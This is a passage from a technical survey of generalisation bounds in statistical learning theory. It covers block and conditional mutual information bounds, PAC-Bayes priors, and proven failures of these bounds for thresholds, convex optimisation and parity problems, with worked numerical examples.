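The paper tests the bound by estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, with the squared error capped at 1. One block does not determine W because the other n − m examples still vary, so Q_j is a Gaussian rather than a single point. With a suitable prior, also centred at μ, each block contributes m/(2(n−m)) nats, and the bound on the average gap is 1/(2√(n−m)). For 100 examples, the bound is 0.050 with blocks of one, 0.071 with two blocks of 50, and infinite with one block of 100.

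Small blocks are not always better. The identity for the best prior applies to each block, so

Σ E[KL(Q_j‖P)] = Σ I(W;S_j) + J · KL(P*‖P).

Splitting the sample into smaller blocks lowers the first sum or leaves it unchanged, but it also adds the penalty for a badly chosen prior once per block. If P is 5 nats from P*, then 1,000 blocks of one example add 5,000 nats, and the bound is above 1.5. The prior in the Gaussian example works well because it uses the true mean, which a real user wouldn't know.

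The paper also shows that block bounds have no good high-probability version when each block is a vanishing fraction of the sample. In its example, an algorithm nearly always returns a perfect predictor. But on a fraction 1/(n ln n) of samples, determined by the contents of the first block, it returns a predictor that is right on the training examples outside that block and wrong on almost everything else. With 10,000 examples, this happens on about one sample in 92,000, and the gap on those samples is about 0.96. Such rare samples hardly affect the average gap, and the block bound still shrinks like 1/√n.

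If a high-probability bound on the gap had the form A + B ln(1/δ), with A going to zero as n grows, it would have to cover the bad samples once δ was below 1/92,000. At that threshold, ln(1/δ) is about 11.4, so B would have to be at least 0.08 even if A were negligible. The linear PAC-Bayes bound with λ = √n has B = 0.01. As n grows, B can shrink no faster than about 1/ln n in the block version, compared with 1/√n in the linear bound. The KL divergence for the whole sample is large on the bad samples because the predictor then identifies nearly all the training examples. The block divergences do not reflect this, because the first block reveals that the algorithm will memorise the other examples but not what they are, and seeing any later block leaves it very unlikely that the algorithm memorised anything.

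### The exact gap of the Gibbs algorithm

For the Gibbs posterior, Aminian and co-authors found an exact formula in 2021. It uses the mutual information and the same divergence with its arguments swapped, which is the KL divergence from the product of the separate distributions of W and S to their joint distribution. Its name is lautum information ("mutual" spelled backwards), written L(W;S) here. If Q is proportional to P(w)exp(−λR̂(w)), then

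E[R(W) − R̂(W)] = ( I(W;S) + L(W;S) ) / λ.

To prove it, write both divergences as averages of log-ratios and add them. The terms in ln P* cancel, because W has the same overall distribution in both cases. What remains is the average of ln Q(W) when W was learned from S, minus its average when W and S are independent. For the Gibbs posterior,

ln Q(w) = ln P(w) − λR̂(w) − (a term that depends only on S).

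The first and last terms have the same average in both cases, so they cancel too. This leaves λ times the difference between the average empirical risk of an independent predictor, which equals E[R(W)], and the average empirical risk of the learned predictor.

The formula also gives a short proof of a bound from the section on priors. Since L(W;S) is never negative, I(W;S) is at most λ times the average gap. By Xu and Raginsky's bound, the square of the average gap is then at most λ/(2n) times the average gap, so the average gap is at most λ/(2n). Xu and Raginsky also used differential privacy to bound I(W;S) by 2λ nats. For λ = 500 and 10,000 examples, this bounds the average gap by 0.22, while λ/(2n) is 0.025.

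In the Gaussian example, a Gibbs posterior with a very wide prior is a Gaussian centred on the sample average, with variance 1/(2λ). The mutual information and lautum information then sum to 2λσ²/n. Dividing by λ gives a generalisation gap of 2σ²/n, the same as for the sample average. With σ = 1, 100 examples and λ = 5,000, the mutual information is 2.3 nats and the lautum information is 97.7 nats, for a total of 100. As λ grows, the posterior narrows to the sample average and both terms grow without bound, but their sum divided by λ stays at 2σ²/n.

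## What does conditional mutual information add?

Mutual information counts everything the predictor W reveals about the training sample S, including details that have nothing to do with overfitting. Suppose the inputs are real numbers drawn from a continuous distribution, and an algorithm places a threshold at one of its n training inputs, picked at random. W then reveals infinitely many digits of that input, so I(W;S) is infinite. The individual-sample bound from the previous section doesn't help, because the threshold equals any given training input with probability 1/n, which makes I(W;Z_i) infinite too. But W reveals only one training input, and the algorithm can hardly overfit the others.

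In *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) avoid this problem by mixing the training examples with an equal number of unused ones and measuring only how well W reveals which examples the algorithm trained on.

### Pairs and coins

Draw 2n examples from the data distribution and arrange them in n pairs. For each pair, flip a fair coin U_i. If U_i = 0, the first example goes into the training sample, and if U_i = 1, the second one does. The other member of the pair is a "ghost" example. Run the algorithm on the n training examples to get W. Then reveal all 2n examples, written Z̃, and measure how much W tells us about the coins:

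CMI = I(W; U | Z̃).

This conditional mutual information is the mutual information between W and the coins with Z̃ held fixed, averaged over Z̃. The ghost examples exist only in the analysis. The training examples are still an ordinary i.i.d. sample, so W has the same distribution as it would in practice.

In the threshold example, W matches one of the 2n listed inputs, which reveals the outcome of one coin flip. The CMI is therefore ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n.

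The pairs and coins affect W only through S, so the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(W;S) = I(W;Z̃) + CMI.

CMI therefore never exceeds I(W;S), as Haghifam, Negrea and colleagues (2020) showed in *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information*. CMI leaves out the information W contains about the list of 2n examples as a whole, and in the threshold example that information is infinite.

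### The basic bound

For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that

|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ √( 2·CMI/n ).

Let D_i(w) be the loss of w on the second example of pair i minus its loss on the first. The ghost loss minus the training loss on pair i is then (1 − 2U_i)D_i(W), which is D_i(W) if U_i = 0 and −D_i(W) if U_i = 1. W is independent of the ghost examples, so its expected loss on them equals its expected risk. The average gap is therefore the mean of (1/n) Σ (1 − 2U_i)D_i(W).

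Now hold Z̃ fixed and apply the Donsker-Varadhan formula to the pair (W, U). The reference distribution replaces U with fresh coins U′ that are independent of W. For any λ > 0, the average gap given Z̃ is at most

( I(W;U) + ln E[exp( (λ/n) Σ (1 − 2U′_i)D_i(W) )] ) / λ,

where I(W;U) is the mutual information for this Z̃. For a fixed W, each term in the sum is D_i(W) or −D_i(W) with equal probability. Its mean is zero and it lies between −1 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality each pair contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²/(2n²)). All n pairs together contribute at most exp(λ²/(2n)). Averaging over Z̃ gives a bound of CMI/λ + λ/(2n), which is smallest at λ = √(2n·CMI). A negative λ covers the other sign.

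This bound is twice as large as the mutual information bound √(I(W;S)/(2n)) for the same number of nats, because a difference between two losses has twice the range of a single loss. The basic CMI bound is therefore tighter only when CMI is less than a quarter of I(W;S). Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, write that the CMI bound is always smaller, but they compare it with a version of the mutual information bound that is twice as large as necessary.

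### Finite, but possibly vacuous

The coins contain n ln 2 nats, so CMI is never larger than that. It is zero if W is independent of the data, and n ln 2 if W reveals every coin. At that maximum the basic bound is √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, which is finite but vacuous. The bound falls below 1 only when CMI is less than n/2.

Even algorithms that generalise well can reach the maximum. In the previous section's example, W was the average of n Gaussian draws, and its true generalisation gap shrank like 1/n. Once we know all 2n draws, the 2^n possible training samples almost surely have different averages, so W determines every coin flip.

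A sharper bound holds when W never errs on the training data, and a short argument proves it for the 0-1 loss. If W errs on one example of a pair, that example must be the ghost, which reveals the coin. This happens in n·E[R(W)] pairs on average, and each of them reveals ln 2 nats. Therefore

E[R(W)] ≤ CMI/(n ln 2).

This bound is informative when CMI is below n ln 2. For small but nonzero training error, Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the average risk is at most twice the average training error plus 3·CMI/n.

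### Finite classes, compression schemes and VC classes

CMI is at most the logarithm of the number of predictors the algorithm could return once Z̃ is fixed, so it is at most ln M for any algorithm that chooses from a class of M predictors. With 100 classifiers and 1,000 examples, the basic CMI bound is 0.096 and the ordinary mutual information bound is 0.048, so conditioning doesn't improve the bound here.

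It helps much more with compression schemes, which Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1986. These algorithms select k training examples and build the predictor from those alone. Given Z̃, there are at most (2n)^k possible selections, so CMI is at most k ln(2n) for every such algorithm, even if the predictors have real-valued parameters.

A support vector machine that separates two classes is a compression scheme, because its boundary depends only on a few support vectors. It is also stable, meaning that removing any other training example leaves the boundary unchanged. Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) show in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* that this stability removes the logarithm from the bound. For linear classifiers with d input features and separable data, the CMI of a support vector machine is at most 2(d+1) ln 2, so its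 average risk is at most 2(d+1)/n. They also note that the logarithm is unavoidable for compression schemes in general.

For a class of VC dimension d, Steinke and Zakynthinou construct an algorithm whose CMI is at most d ln n + 2. It minimises the training error and breaks ties by a fixed ranking of the predictors. The algorithm still returns the same predictor if we relabel the training examples with that predictor's labels and add any number of new examples labelled in the same way. The predictors that the algorithm can return therefore all label the 2n examples differently. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, the class can label 2n examples in at most e²n^d ways.

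This result doesn't cover every algorithm that minimises the training error. Many thresholds usually fit a sample equally well, and an algorithm could choose one whose later digits encode the whole training set. Its CMI would be close to n ln 2, although the VC dimension of thresholds is 1. But if the labels come from a true threshold, an algorithm that places its threshold at the smallest positive training input has a CMI below 2 ln 2 for any n. That input is the smallest positive one in the whole list with probability 1/2, the second smallest with probability at least 1/4, and so on, so it reveals little about which examples were used for training. With 10,000 training examples, the average risk is at most 0.0002.

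Steinke and Zakynthinou conjectured that every VC class has a learning algorithm that avoids the ln n factor, but Haghifam and colleagues disproved this for algorithms that must return a member of the class.

CMI also gives finite bounds for some randomised algorithms where mutual information does not. If replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most τ, CMI is at most τn. For the random threshold at the start of this section, τ is 1/n, so the bound is 1 nat, compared with a true value of 0.69 nats. The same condition does not bound I(W;S), which is infinite in that example.

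### Predictions, losses and differences

The proof of the basic bound uses W only through the differences D_i(W), so information that never reaches the losses, such as the hidden digits of a threshold, need not count. Researchers have replaced W with three successively smaller summaries:

- F, the predictions on all 2n inputs. Harutyunyan and co-authors introduced this version, called f-CMI, in 2021. It also suits methods without a fixed set of parameters, such as ensembles.
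- L, the 2n losses. Steinke and Zakynthinou call this version evaluated CMI.
- ΔL, the n differences between paired losses. Wang and Mao use these in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (2023).

Given Z̃, we can calculate F from W, L from F and the true labels, and ΔL from L. The data-processing inequality states that such calculations cannot add information about the coins, so

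I(ΔL;U|Z̃) ≤ I(L;U|Z̃) ≤ I(F;U|Z̃) ≤ I(W;U|Z̃).

We can also drop the conditioning on Z̃. The coins are independent of Z̃, so I(ΔL;U) is at most I(ΔL;U|Z̃). Applying the proof to one pair at a time then bounds the average gap by the mean of √(2·I(ΔL_i;U_i)). Each term involves only one coin and one number, so it is far easier to estimate than the information in millions of weights. However, the result holds for only one loss function, while a bound on the original CMI covers every loss between 0 and 1.

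Evaluated CMI also avoids the problem with hidden digits. Haghifam and colleagues prove that evaluated CMI is at most d ln(6n) for every algorithm that returns members of a class of VC dimension d, because predictors in the class can label the 2n inputs in at most (6n)^d ways. The argument for zero training error uses only the losses, so it also applies to evaluated CMI.

The table applies these results to linear classifiers with nine input features, which have VC dimension 10. It assumes 10,000 training examples and no training errors.

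| Algorithm | Quantity | Upper limit in nats | Average risk at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that returns a linear classifier | Evaluated CMI | 110 | 0.016 |
| Any compression scheme with k = 10 | CMI | 99 | 0.014 |
| Fixed ranking of the classifiers | CMI | 94 | 0.014 |
| Support vector machine | CMI | 13.9 | 0.002 |

Haghifam and colleagues also show that if an algorithm never errs on its training data, then for any data distribution its average risk goes to zero exactly when its evaluated CMI grows more slowly than n.

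### Leaving one example out

Another version uses n + 1 examples instead of 2n. Leave out one of them at random, say number V, and train on the rest. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap is then at most

((n+1)/n) · √( I(W;V|Z̃)/2 ),

where Z̃ now lists the n + 1 examples. Calculating this information means considering n + 1 possible training samples instead of 2^n.

The data-processing inequality doesn't determine whether this bound is tighter than the paired one, because V comes from a different experiment and is not a function of the coins. This bound can be much looser because the information, though at most ln(n+1), is not divided by n. If the missing example can be identified exactly from W, the bound at n = 10,000 is above 2.

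*On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the bound never becomes small. The data are flips of a biased coin that lands heads with probability p, W is the share of heads in the training sample, and the loss is the squared error. The true gap is 2p(1−p)/n, which shrinks as n grows. But the list gives the total number of heads and W gives the number in training, so together they reveal whether the flip left out of training was heads. For p = 0.4, this is 0.67 nats of information at any sample size, and the bound approaches 0.58.

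### Priors that depend on all 2n examples

In the PAC-Bayes counterpart, the prior may depend on all 2n examples, including the training data, as long as it doesn't depend on which member of each pair is in the training sample. Jean-Yves Audibert and Catoni used such priors, called almost exchangeable, years before anyone defined CMI.

The proof holds Z̃ fixed and treats the coins as the only random quantity. The prior P(Z̃) doesn't depend on the coins, so we can swap the averages over the two, as in the standard PAC-Bayes proof. Averaging over the ghost examples then gives a bound on the risk. For λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, for all Q at once,

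R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + λ/(2n) + ( E[KL(Q‖P(Z̃))] + ln(1/δ) ) / λ,

where E averages over the ghost examples only.

As before, the best prior is an average posterior, here averaged over all 2^n ways the coins could fall. Grünwald and colleagues show that with this prior, the expected KL is exactly the CMI. So CMI has the same relation to these bounds as I(W;S) has to ordinary PAC-Bayes bounds.

For a given Z̃, a deterministic algorithm can return at most 2^n different predictors, so a prior can give each of them positive probability. This keeps the KL finite without adding noise to the weights. For the VC algorithm with the fixed ranking, some prior makes the KL at most d ln(2n) whatever the ghost examples are, so the user never needs to see them. For thresholds with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the KL is at most 9.9 nats and the margin is 0.051.

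Grünwald and colleagues also allow the prior to depend on k of the training examples, which adds a penalty of at most k ln(2n) nats. Unlike with sample splitting, all n examples stay in the error estimate. This approach is attractive when k = 10, where the penalty is 99 nats at n = 10,000. When k is half the sample, the penalty is above 11,000 nats even with an exact count of the possible selections, and sample splitting is far better.

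### A fast rate for VC classes

With noisy labels, the training error doesn't go to zero, so the bounds above shrink no faster than √(CMI/n). Grünwald and colleagues obtain a fast rate under the Bernstein condition from the section on priors, with constant K ≥ 1. For losses between 0 and 1 and an algorithm that minimises the training error, their theorem implies

E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ 28.9 K·CMI/n,

as long as 7.2 K·CMI/n is at most 1. Other algorithms pay an extra term, which is the average amount by which their training error exceeds that of the best predictor w*. Under weaker forms of the Bernstein condition, the exponent of CMI/n lies between 1/2 and 1.

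Grünwald and colleagues work with excess losses, meaning the loss of w minus the loss of w* on the same example. Earlier proofs had a variance term containing the squared excess losses of both examples in each pair. They kept this term small by choosing a small λ, which leads to the slow rate. Grünwald and colleagues found an inequality whose squared term involves only the ghost example. The average of this term over ghost examples is the expected squared excess loss, which the Bernstein condition controls as before.

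For thresholds with a fifth of the labels flipped at random, K is 1.67 and CMI is at most ln(2n). The fast bound on the average gap is 0.048 at 10,000 examples, slightly worse than the 0.045 from the basic bound. At a million examples, the fast bound is 0.0007 and the basic bound is 0.0054.

The high-probability version has an additional term of about 173 K ln(1/δ)/√n, which doesn't contain the KL. Some term of order 1/√n is unavoidable, because even the training error of a single fixed predictor fluctuates by that much. But the constant here is so large that in the threshold example with δ = 0.05, the term alone is 8.6 at 10,000 examples and falls below 1 only after about 750,000.

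### Why CMI is awkward as a certificate

One dataset is not enough to calculate CMI, for the same reasons as with I(W;S). Estimating it directly requires ghost examples and repeated training. Someone who has n spare examples can instead test the trained predictor on them once. With 10,000 spare examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.012 at 95% confidence for that particular predictor.

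The guarantee also holds only on average over training samples. Suppose an algorithm returns a fixed predictor 99% of the time and memorises its training data otherwise. Its CMI is about 0.01 n ln 2, or 69 nats for 10,000 examples, so an algorithm with a CMI of 69 nats can still have a 1% chance of overfitting completely. For the support vector machine in the table, the bound of 0.002 on the average risk becomes 0.04 at 95% confidence by Markov's inequality. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that CMI seems unable to give the best possible sample sizes for high-confidence guarantees.

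A bound on the KL that holds for every possible list of examples, such as d ln(2n), avoids these problems, but it is as pessimistic as the VC theory it comes from. Measured values for neural networks come from training on many random splits of the data.

### Leaving out more than one example

Lu and colleagues connect most of these bounds by varying how many examples the analysis leaves out. They draw n + m examples, divide them into k equal blocks, and choose n/k training examples at random from each block. Setting m = k = n makes each block a pair and gives a CMI bound for individual pairs, while m = k = 1 gives the leave-one-out bound. As m grows, identifying the training examples among the n + m becomes as hard as describing them from scratch. For a finite class, the conditional mutual information then approaches ordinary mutual information, and the bound approaches Xu and Raginsky's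 for k = 1 and the individual-sample bound for k = n.

Both m and k exist only in the analysis, so one can choose them to make the bound small. In the coin-flip example, leaving out many more examples than the algorithm trains on removes most of the excess in the leave-one-out bound. To estimate the mean of a Gaussian, Lu and colleagues use blocks of three, with two examples for training and one left out. In their simulations, the resulting bound is tighter than both the individual-sample bound and the bound for individual pairs. They also find that conditioning on one example at a time, instead of a whole block, can tighten the bounds further. Even the leave-one-out bound then goes to zero in the coin-flip example.

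These comparisons all involve estimating a mean, either freely or from two candidate values. Finding the best m and k is intractable in general.

Lu and colleagues also prove an exact result for the 0-1 loss and algorithms that ignore the order of their training examples. In the version with pairs, the mutual information between the loss on one example and its coin is a fixed function of the average training error and the average risk. For example, if the average training error is 0 and the average risk is 5%, the information is 0.018 nats. One can therefore calculate the average risk exactly from the average training error and the information. But the coin only determines whether the loss is a training loss or a test loss, so anyone who could calculate this information exactly would already know the average risk.

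## Where do the bounds provably fail?

The true generalisation gap can be far below the bound, so a predictor with a large bound may still generalise well. Researchers have proved that the bound must be this loose in some easy learning problems, even with the best possible prior. In most of these results, every algorithm has a bad data distribution, which can differ from one algorithm to the next.

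### Thresholds on a line

A threshold classifier labels a number positive if it lies above some cut-off. Suppose the labels come from a true threshold, without noise. Any algorithm that returns a threshold with no training errors needs fewer than 50 examples to get its error rate below 25% with 99% confidence, however many possible inputs there are.

In 2020, Livni and Moran, in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, proved that PAC-Bayes bounds cannot establish this fact. Fix the sample size n and any learning algorithm, which may add noise or return predictors that are not thresholds. For every number K, there is a noise-free distribution such that, for every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

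KL(Q‖P) > K or R(Q) > 1/4.

The prior may even depend on the data distribution. If the algorithm's risk is at most 1/4 on 99% of samples, the KL divergence exceeds K on at least 5% of samples. The average posterior P* is one of the allowed priors, and with this prior the expected KL divergence equals the mutual information I(W;S). The mutual information is therefore above 0.05K, and because K can be arbitrarily large, it has no upper limit either.

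The proof starts with Ramsey theory, the branch of combinatorics that finds regular patterns in large structures. If there are enough possible inputs, then on some large subset of them the algorithm's output depends almost entirely on the order and labels of the training inputs rather than their values. Suppose the data distribution is uniform on this subset and the true threshold is in the middle. Under an accurate posterior, the probability of a positive label must rise from near 0 on the left to near 1 on the right. It barely changes between neighbouring training inputs, so it must jump by roughly 1/n or more at one of them. The jump shows where that training input is. With the other inputs held fixed, that input could have been anywhere in a long interval, and no single prior is close to the posteriors for most of these positions.

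No single distribution is bad for every algorithm. If the inputs have a known continuous distribution, an algorithm can choose among 100 thresholds placed at that distribution's percentiles. One of these thresholds has a risk of at most 1%, and the KL divergence from a uniform prior over them is at most ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats.

The theorem also applies only when the number of possible inputs is enormous. For ten training examples, taking the logarithm of that number ten times must still leave more than about 10^78. Inputs stored as 64-bit numbers can take only 2^64 values, so a uniform prior gives a KL of at most 44.4 nats. With 10,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, Maurer's bound on the error is then 0.5%. Livni and Moran call the mild dependence on the number of inputs perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. The theorem shows that PAC-Bayes cannot explain why thresholds are learnable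 at unlimited precision, but it has no practical effect on thresholds stored in a computer.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when it predicts one example at a time. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line, because the adversary can keep halving the interval that contains the cut-off. Linear classifiers with real-valued inputs include thresholds as a special case, so the result covers them too.

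### How much information a threshold must carry

In *Learners that Use Little Information*, Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) had already proved a lower bound on mutual information, but only for algorithms that always return a threshold and never err on the training data. For any such algorithm on N possible inputs, there is a noise-free distribution for which I(W;S) is at least of order (log log N)/n².

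The argument uses samples in which all but two examples are copies of the smallest input. The other two are a negative example at i and a positive example at j, so the algorithm must place its threshold between them. A deterministic algorithm's thresholds form the upper half of a table with a row for each i and a column for each j, and symmetry gives the lower half.

A table with 2^k rows always has a row or column with at least k + 1 different thresholds. The proof is by induction. The top-left quarter has a row with k different thresholds, all in the lower half of the inputs, and the bottom-right quarter has a column with k different thresholds, all in the upper half. The cell where this row and column cross adds a new threshold to one of them.

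Now fix i at such a row and draw j at random from the columns that give different thresholds. The output determines j, and specifying j takes about log k bits, where k = log N. The same argument applies to a column.

The factor 1/n² comes from the chance that the two special examples occupy the last two places in the sample. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) removes this factor using the fact that shuffling the sample before training cannot increase the mutual information. It also combines d separate threshold problems into a class of VC dimension d, for which the information is at least of order d log log(N/d).

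The lower bound for thresholds is tight up to a constant. An algorithm that picks at random among all thresholds that fit the sample has mutual information of at most log₂ log₂ N + 1 bits. For 64-bit inputs that is 7 bits, or 4.9 nats, which limits the average risk to 0.0005 with 10,000 examples. For some classes the information doesn't grow with N. If each classifier marks a single input as positive, picking at random among those that fit the sample reveals at most 2 bits, provided the sample size is at most N/2.

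Bassily and colleagues also construct an algorithm that never errs on its training data and whose output carries a bounded number of bits about that data at every sample size n. But with probability at least 1/n, it returns a predictor with a risk of at least 1/2. Low mutual information therefore cannot guarantee a small generalisation gap with very high confidence, and the factor 1/δ in the high-probability bound is not an artefact of the proof.

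CMI avoids the problem with thresholds because it does not count information about where the listed inputs lie. As the previous section showed, some accurate threshold algorithms have small CMI no matter how many inputs are possible, and every algorithm that returns a threshold has small evaluated CMI.

### Gradient descent on convex losses

Stochastic convex optimisation is the task of choosing a vector w to minimise an expected loss, where the loss on each example is convex in w. In the standard version, w lies in a ball of radius R, and moving w a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. Suitably tuned gradient descent comes within ε of the lowest possible expected loss with about (LR/ε)² examples, whatever the dimension of w. Some other methods that minimise the training loss need a number of examples proportional to the dimension. A bound that only counts parameters can't explain this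 difference, but one that depends on the algorithm might.

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) adapted the bounds to this setting in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*. They bounded the average gap by LR√(2I(W;S)/n) and by LR√(8·CMI/n), then showed that both bounds can fail for gradient descent.

In the simplest example, each data point z is a vector of length 2n² with a 1 in one random position and 0 elsewhere. The loss of a weight vector w on z is −⟨w,z⟩. Starting from zero, gradient descent takes n² steps of size n^(−3/2). If no position repeats in the training data, it returns a vector with 1/√n at each position that occurred and 0 elsewhere. With n = 10,000 training examples, the training loss is −0.01 and the risk is almost exactly 0, so the generalisation gap is 0.01. But the non-zero positions reveal nearly every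 coin flip, so CMI is close to n ln 2 and the bound is about 2.4, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 2.

Evaluated CMI doesn't help, because the losses reveal the same coins. The individual-sample version also fails. However, an older method gives a bound of 0.08 using algorithmic stability, which limits how much the loss can change when one training example is replaced.

This example shows little about learning in general, because every w in the unit ball has nearly the same risk. An algorithm that always returned zero would do just as well, and its output would reveal nothing about the training data.

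A natural remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the final weights and analyse the noisy version. Haghifam and colleagues constructed a second problem in which no amount of noise works. In some coordinates all n training examples are zero, and gradient descent shifts the weights slightly in each of these coordinates, in a way that identifies the training set. If the noise is too weak to hide these shifts, CMI is of order n. If it is strong enough, it changes the loss by a constant amount because its effect adds up over so many dimensions. The construction needs about 10^34 dimensions for 100 examples.

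PAC-Bayes bounds that use the average posterior as the prior fail with constant probability on the same problem. Haghifam and colleagues leave open whether another prior could give a tighter high-probability bound.

### Every accurate learner

*Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (Livni, 2024) extends the failure of mutual information bounds from gradient descent to all accurate learners. Each data vector has d entries, each set to 1/√d or −1/√d by a biased coin flip. The loss is the squared distance between the learner's output w and the data vector, so the best w is the true mean. For any learner that comes within ε < 1/54 of the lowest risk with n examples, there is a distribution for which the mutual information between w and the sample is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors.

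The proof uses a "fingerprinting" lemma from research on privacy attacks. An estimate of a coin's bias can't be accurate across a wide range of biases unless it correlates with the observed flips. Correlation requires some mutual information, and the contributions of the d coordinates add up, so the information grows in proportion to d for fixed n and ε. The constant in the proof is about 3 × 10^(−29), so the theorem describes how the information grows, not its size for a realistic d.

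In one numerical example, the training set has 1,000 vectors, each with 64,000 entries set by fair coin flips, and the loss is half the squared distance. The learner returns the average of the training vectors, which minimises the training loss. Its expected generalisation gap is 1/n, or 0.001. Each coordinate of the average contributes about 4.2 nats of mutual information, for a total of about 268,000 nats. The squared lengths cancel from the gap, so the mutual information bound can be computed for the loss −⟨w,z⟩ with L = R = 1, which gives 23.

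Livni shows that rounding w to a finite grid recovers only a bound of order √(d/n), which simply counting the grid points also gives. Unlimited precision is therefore not the cause of the failure here, as it is for thresholds.

CMI is at most n ln 2 in any dimension, and Livni left open whether it could be much smaller for learners with the optimal error rate. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) proved in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that it cannot. For some problems, every learner that reliably comes within ε of the lowest risk has a CMI of order at least 1/ε² for some distribution. For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic, the corresponding lower bound is of order 1/ε. These are also the optimal sample sizes, so a learner that uses no more examples than necessary has a CMI of order n. The CMI bound then stays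 above a constant, however small the true gap becomes.

In the numerical example, each training vector contributes 1/n, or 0.001, to its own inner product with the average. The other training vectors are nearly perpendicular to it and add random noise of about 0.0001. Someone who knows the average and sees a training vector next to a fresh one can therefore almost always tell which is which. CMI is about 693 nats, and the bound is 2.4.

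Attias and colleagues turn this into an attack that identifies a constant fraction of the training examples and rarely mistakes new examples for training examples. In these problems, accurate learners that use as few examples as possible must memorise part of their data in this sense, but they still generalise.

### Compressing the learned model

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, responded by measuring the information in a compressed copy of the model. They project w onto a few random directions, add noise or round the result, and map it back to the original space. The bound contains the CMI of the compressed model plus the difference between the average generalisation gaps of the original and compressed models.

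For the loss −L⟨w,z⟩ with data vectors of length at most 1, this gives an average gap of at most 8LR/√n. The result holds for every algorithm, distribution and number of dimensions, and projecting onto a single direction is enough. It also covers the squared-distance loss, because the additional terms cancel from the gap. The counterexamples therefore don't rule out every bound based on CMI.

But a much simpler argument gives a smaller bound here. The average gap is L times the average inner product of W with the difference between the sample mean and the true mean, which is at most LR/√n by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Neither argument gives the 1/n rate of the numerical example.

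Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove that, for this loss, any algorithm can be compressed so that its average gap stays nearly the same and no attacker can reliably identify a substantial share of the training data from the compressed model. They conclude that memorisation is not necessary for good generalisation. But they don't prove that the compressed model predicts as well as the original, and a small gap doesn't imply that it does, since even a model that ignores its data has an average gap of zero. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Attias and colleagues, which concerns learners with low risk.

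### Why the loss differences still reveal the data

An alternative to compressing the model is to leave it unchanged and measure less of its output. The smallest standard measure uses only the difference between the two losses in each pair of examples. Yueksel (October 2026) proved in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* that accuracy forces this measure to be large too.

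The theorem covers a family of linear prediction problems that includes regularised logistic regression, with a dimension at least proportional to n. It considers learners that return a w in the unit ball, use the optimal number of examples up to a constant factor, and come within ε of the lowest risk on every distribution in the family. For each of them, the loss differences carry of order n bits of information about the coins under some distribution. If one adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ to the loss differences, the worst-case information is of order

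n/(1 + (τ/ε)²).

Noise as large as ε itself therefore hides only part of the information. The main results have a computer-checked proof in Lean.

Yueksel also explains that the bounds are so loose because they multiply the information term by the full range of possible loss differences. That range is 2 in the numerical example, although the actual differences are only about 0.001. Replacing the range with the root-mean-square size of the differences lowers the bound to 0.0012. Yueksel shows that the corrected bound has the right order of magnitude on average over the family of distributions.

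But the root-mean-square loss difference is already an upper bound on the average gap, without any information term. In the example it is 0.0010, slightly below the bound with that term. Like CMI, it can't be calculated from the training data alone.

The table shows bounds on the average gap for the example with 1,000 vectors in 64,000 dimensions.

| Method | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 23 |
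| CMI, or loss-difference CMI scaled by the range | 2.4 |
| Random projection and quantisation | 0.25 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz inequality | 0.032 |
| CMI scaled by the root-mean-square loss difference | 0.0012 |
| Root-mean-square loss difference alone | 0.0010 |
| True average gap | 0.0010 |

### No formula is tight everywhere

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar et al., 2023) considers overparameterised models, which could fit far more labels than there are training examples. It proves that a bound calculated only from the training set and the learned predictor cannot be tight for all algorithms and distributions.

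A network that fits 1,000 labelled images perfectly has a risk of 0 if its predictions on all other images are correct, and about 1/2 if the true labels of those images are decided by coin flips. The training set and the network can be identical in both cases, so any formula that uses only these two gives the same number for both.

A bound may also use knowledge of the algorithm, as stability bounds do. Gastpar and co-authors prove that if an algorithm performs well on a rich enough set of distributions, no such bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

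A parity rule labels a string of 100 bits by whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. An algorithm looks for a parity rule that fits 100 random examples. With probability 29%, the training strings are linearly independent in arithmetic modulo 2, and exactly one parity rule fits them, whatever their labels. In that case, if the labels follow a parity rule, the algorithm finds it and has a risk of 0. If the labels are coin flips, the algorithm still fits the sample perfectly, but its risk is 1/2.

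Nobody can tell these two cases apart from the sample, even if they know the algorithm. A bound that holds with 95% confidence for every distribution must therefore be about 1/2 or more on most such samples, including those where the true risk is 0. With 120 examples, the two cases can almost always be told apart, because some parity rule fits random labels only about once in a million samples.

These theorems allow a bound to be tight on the distributions that matter in practice, such as those of real images, and loose on others. But in the overparameterised setting, a bound that makes no assumptions about the data distribution will be loose on some distributions where the algorithm does well.

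### Changing the parameters without changing the KL

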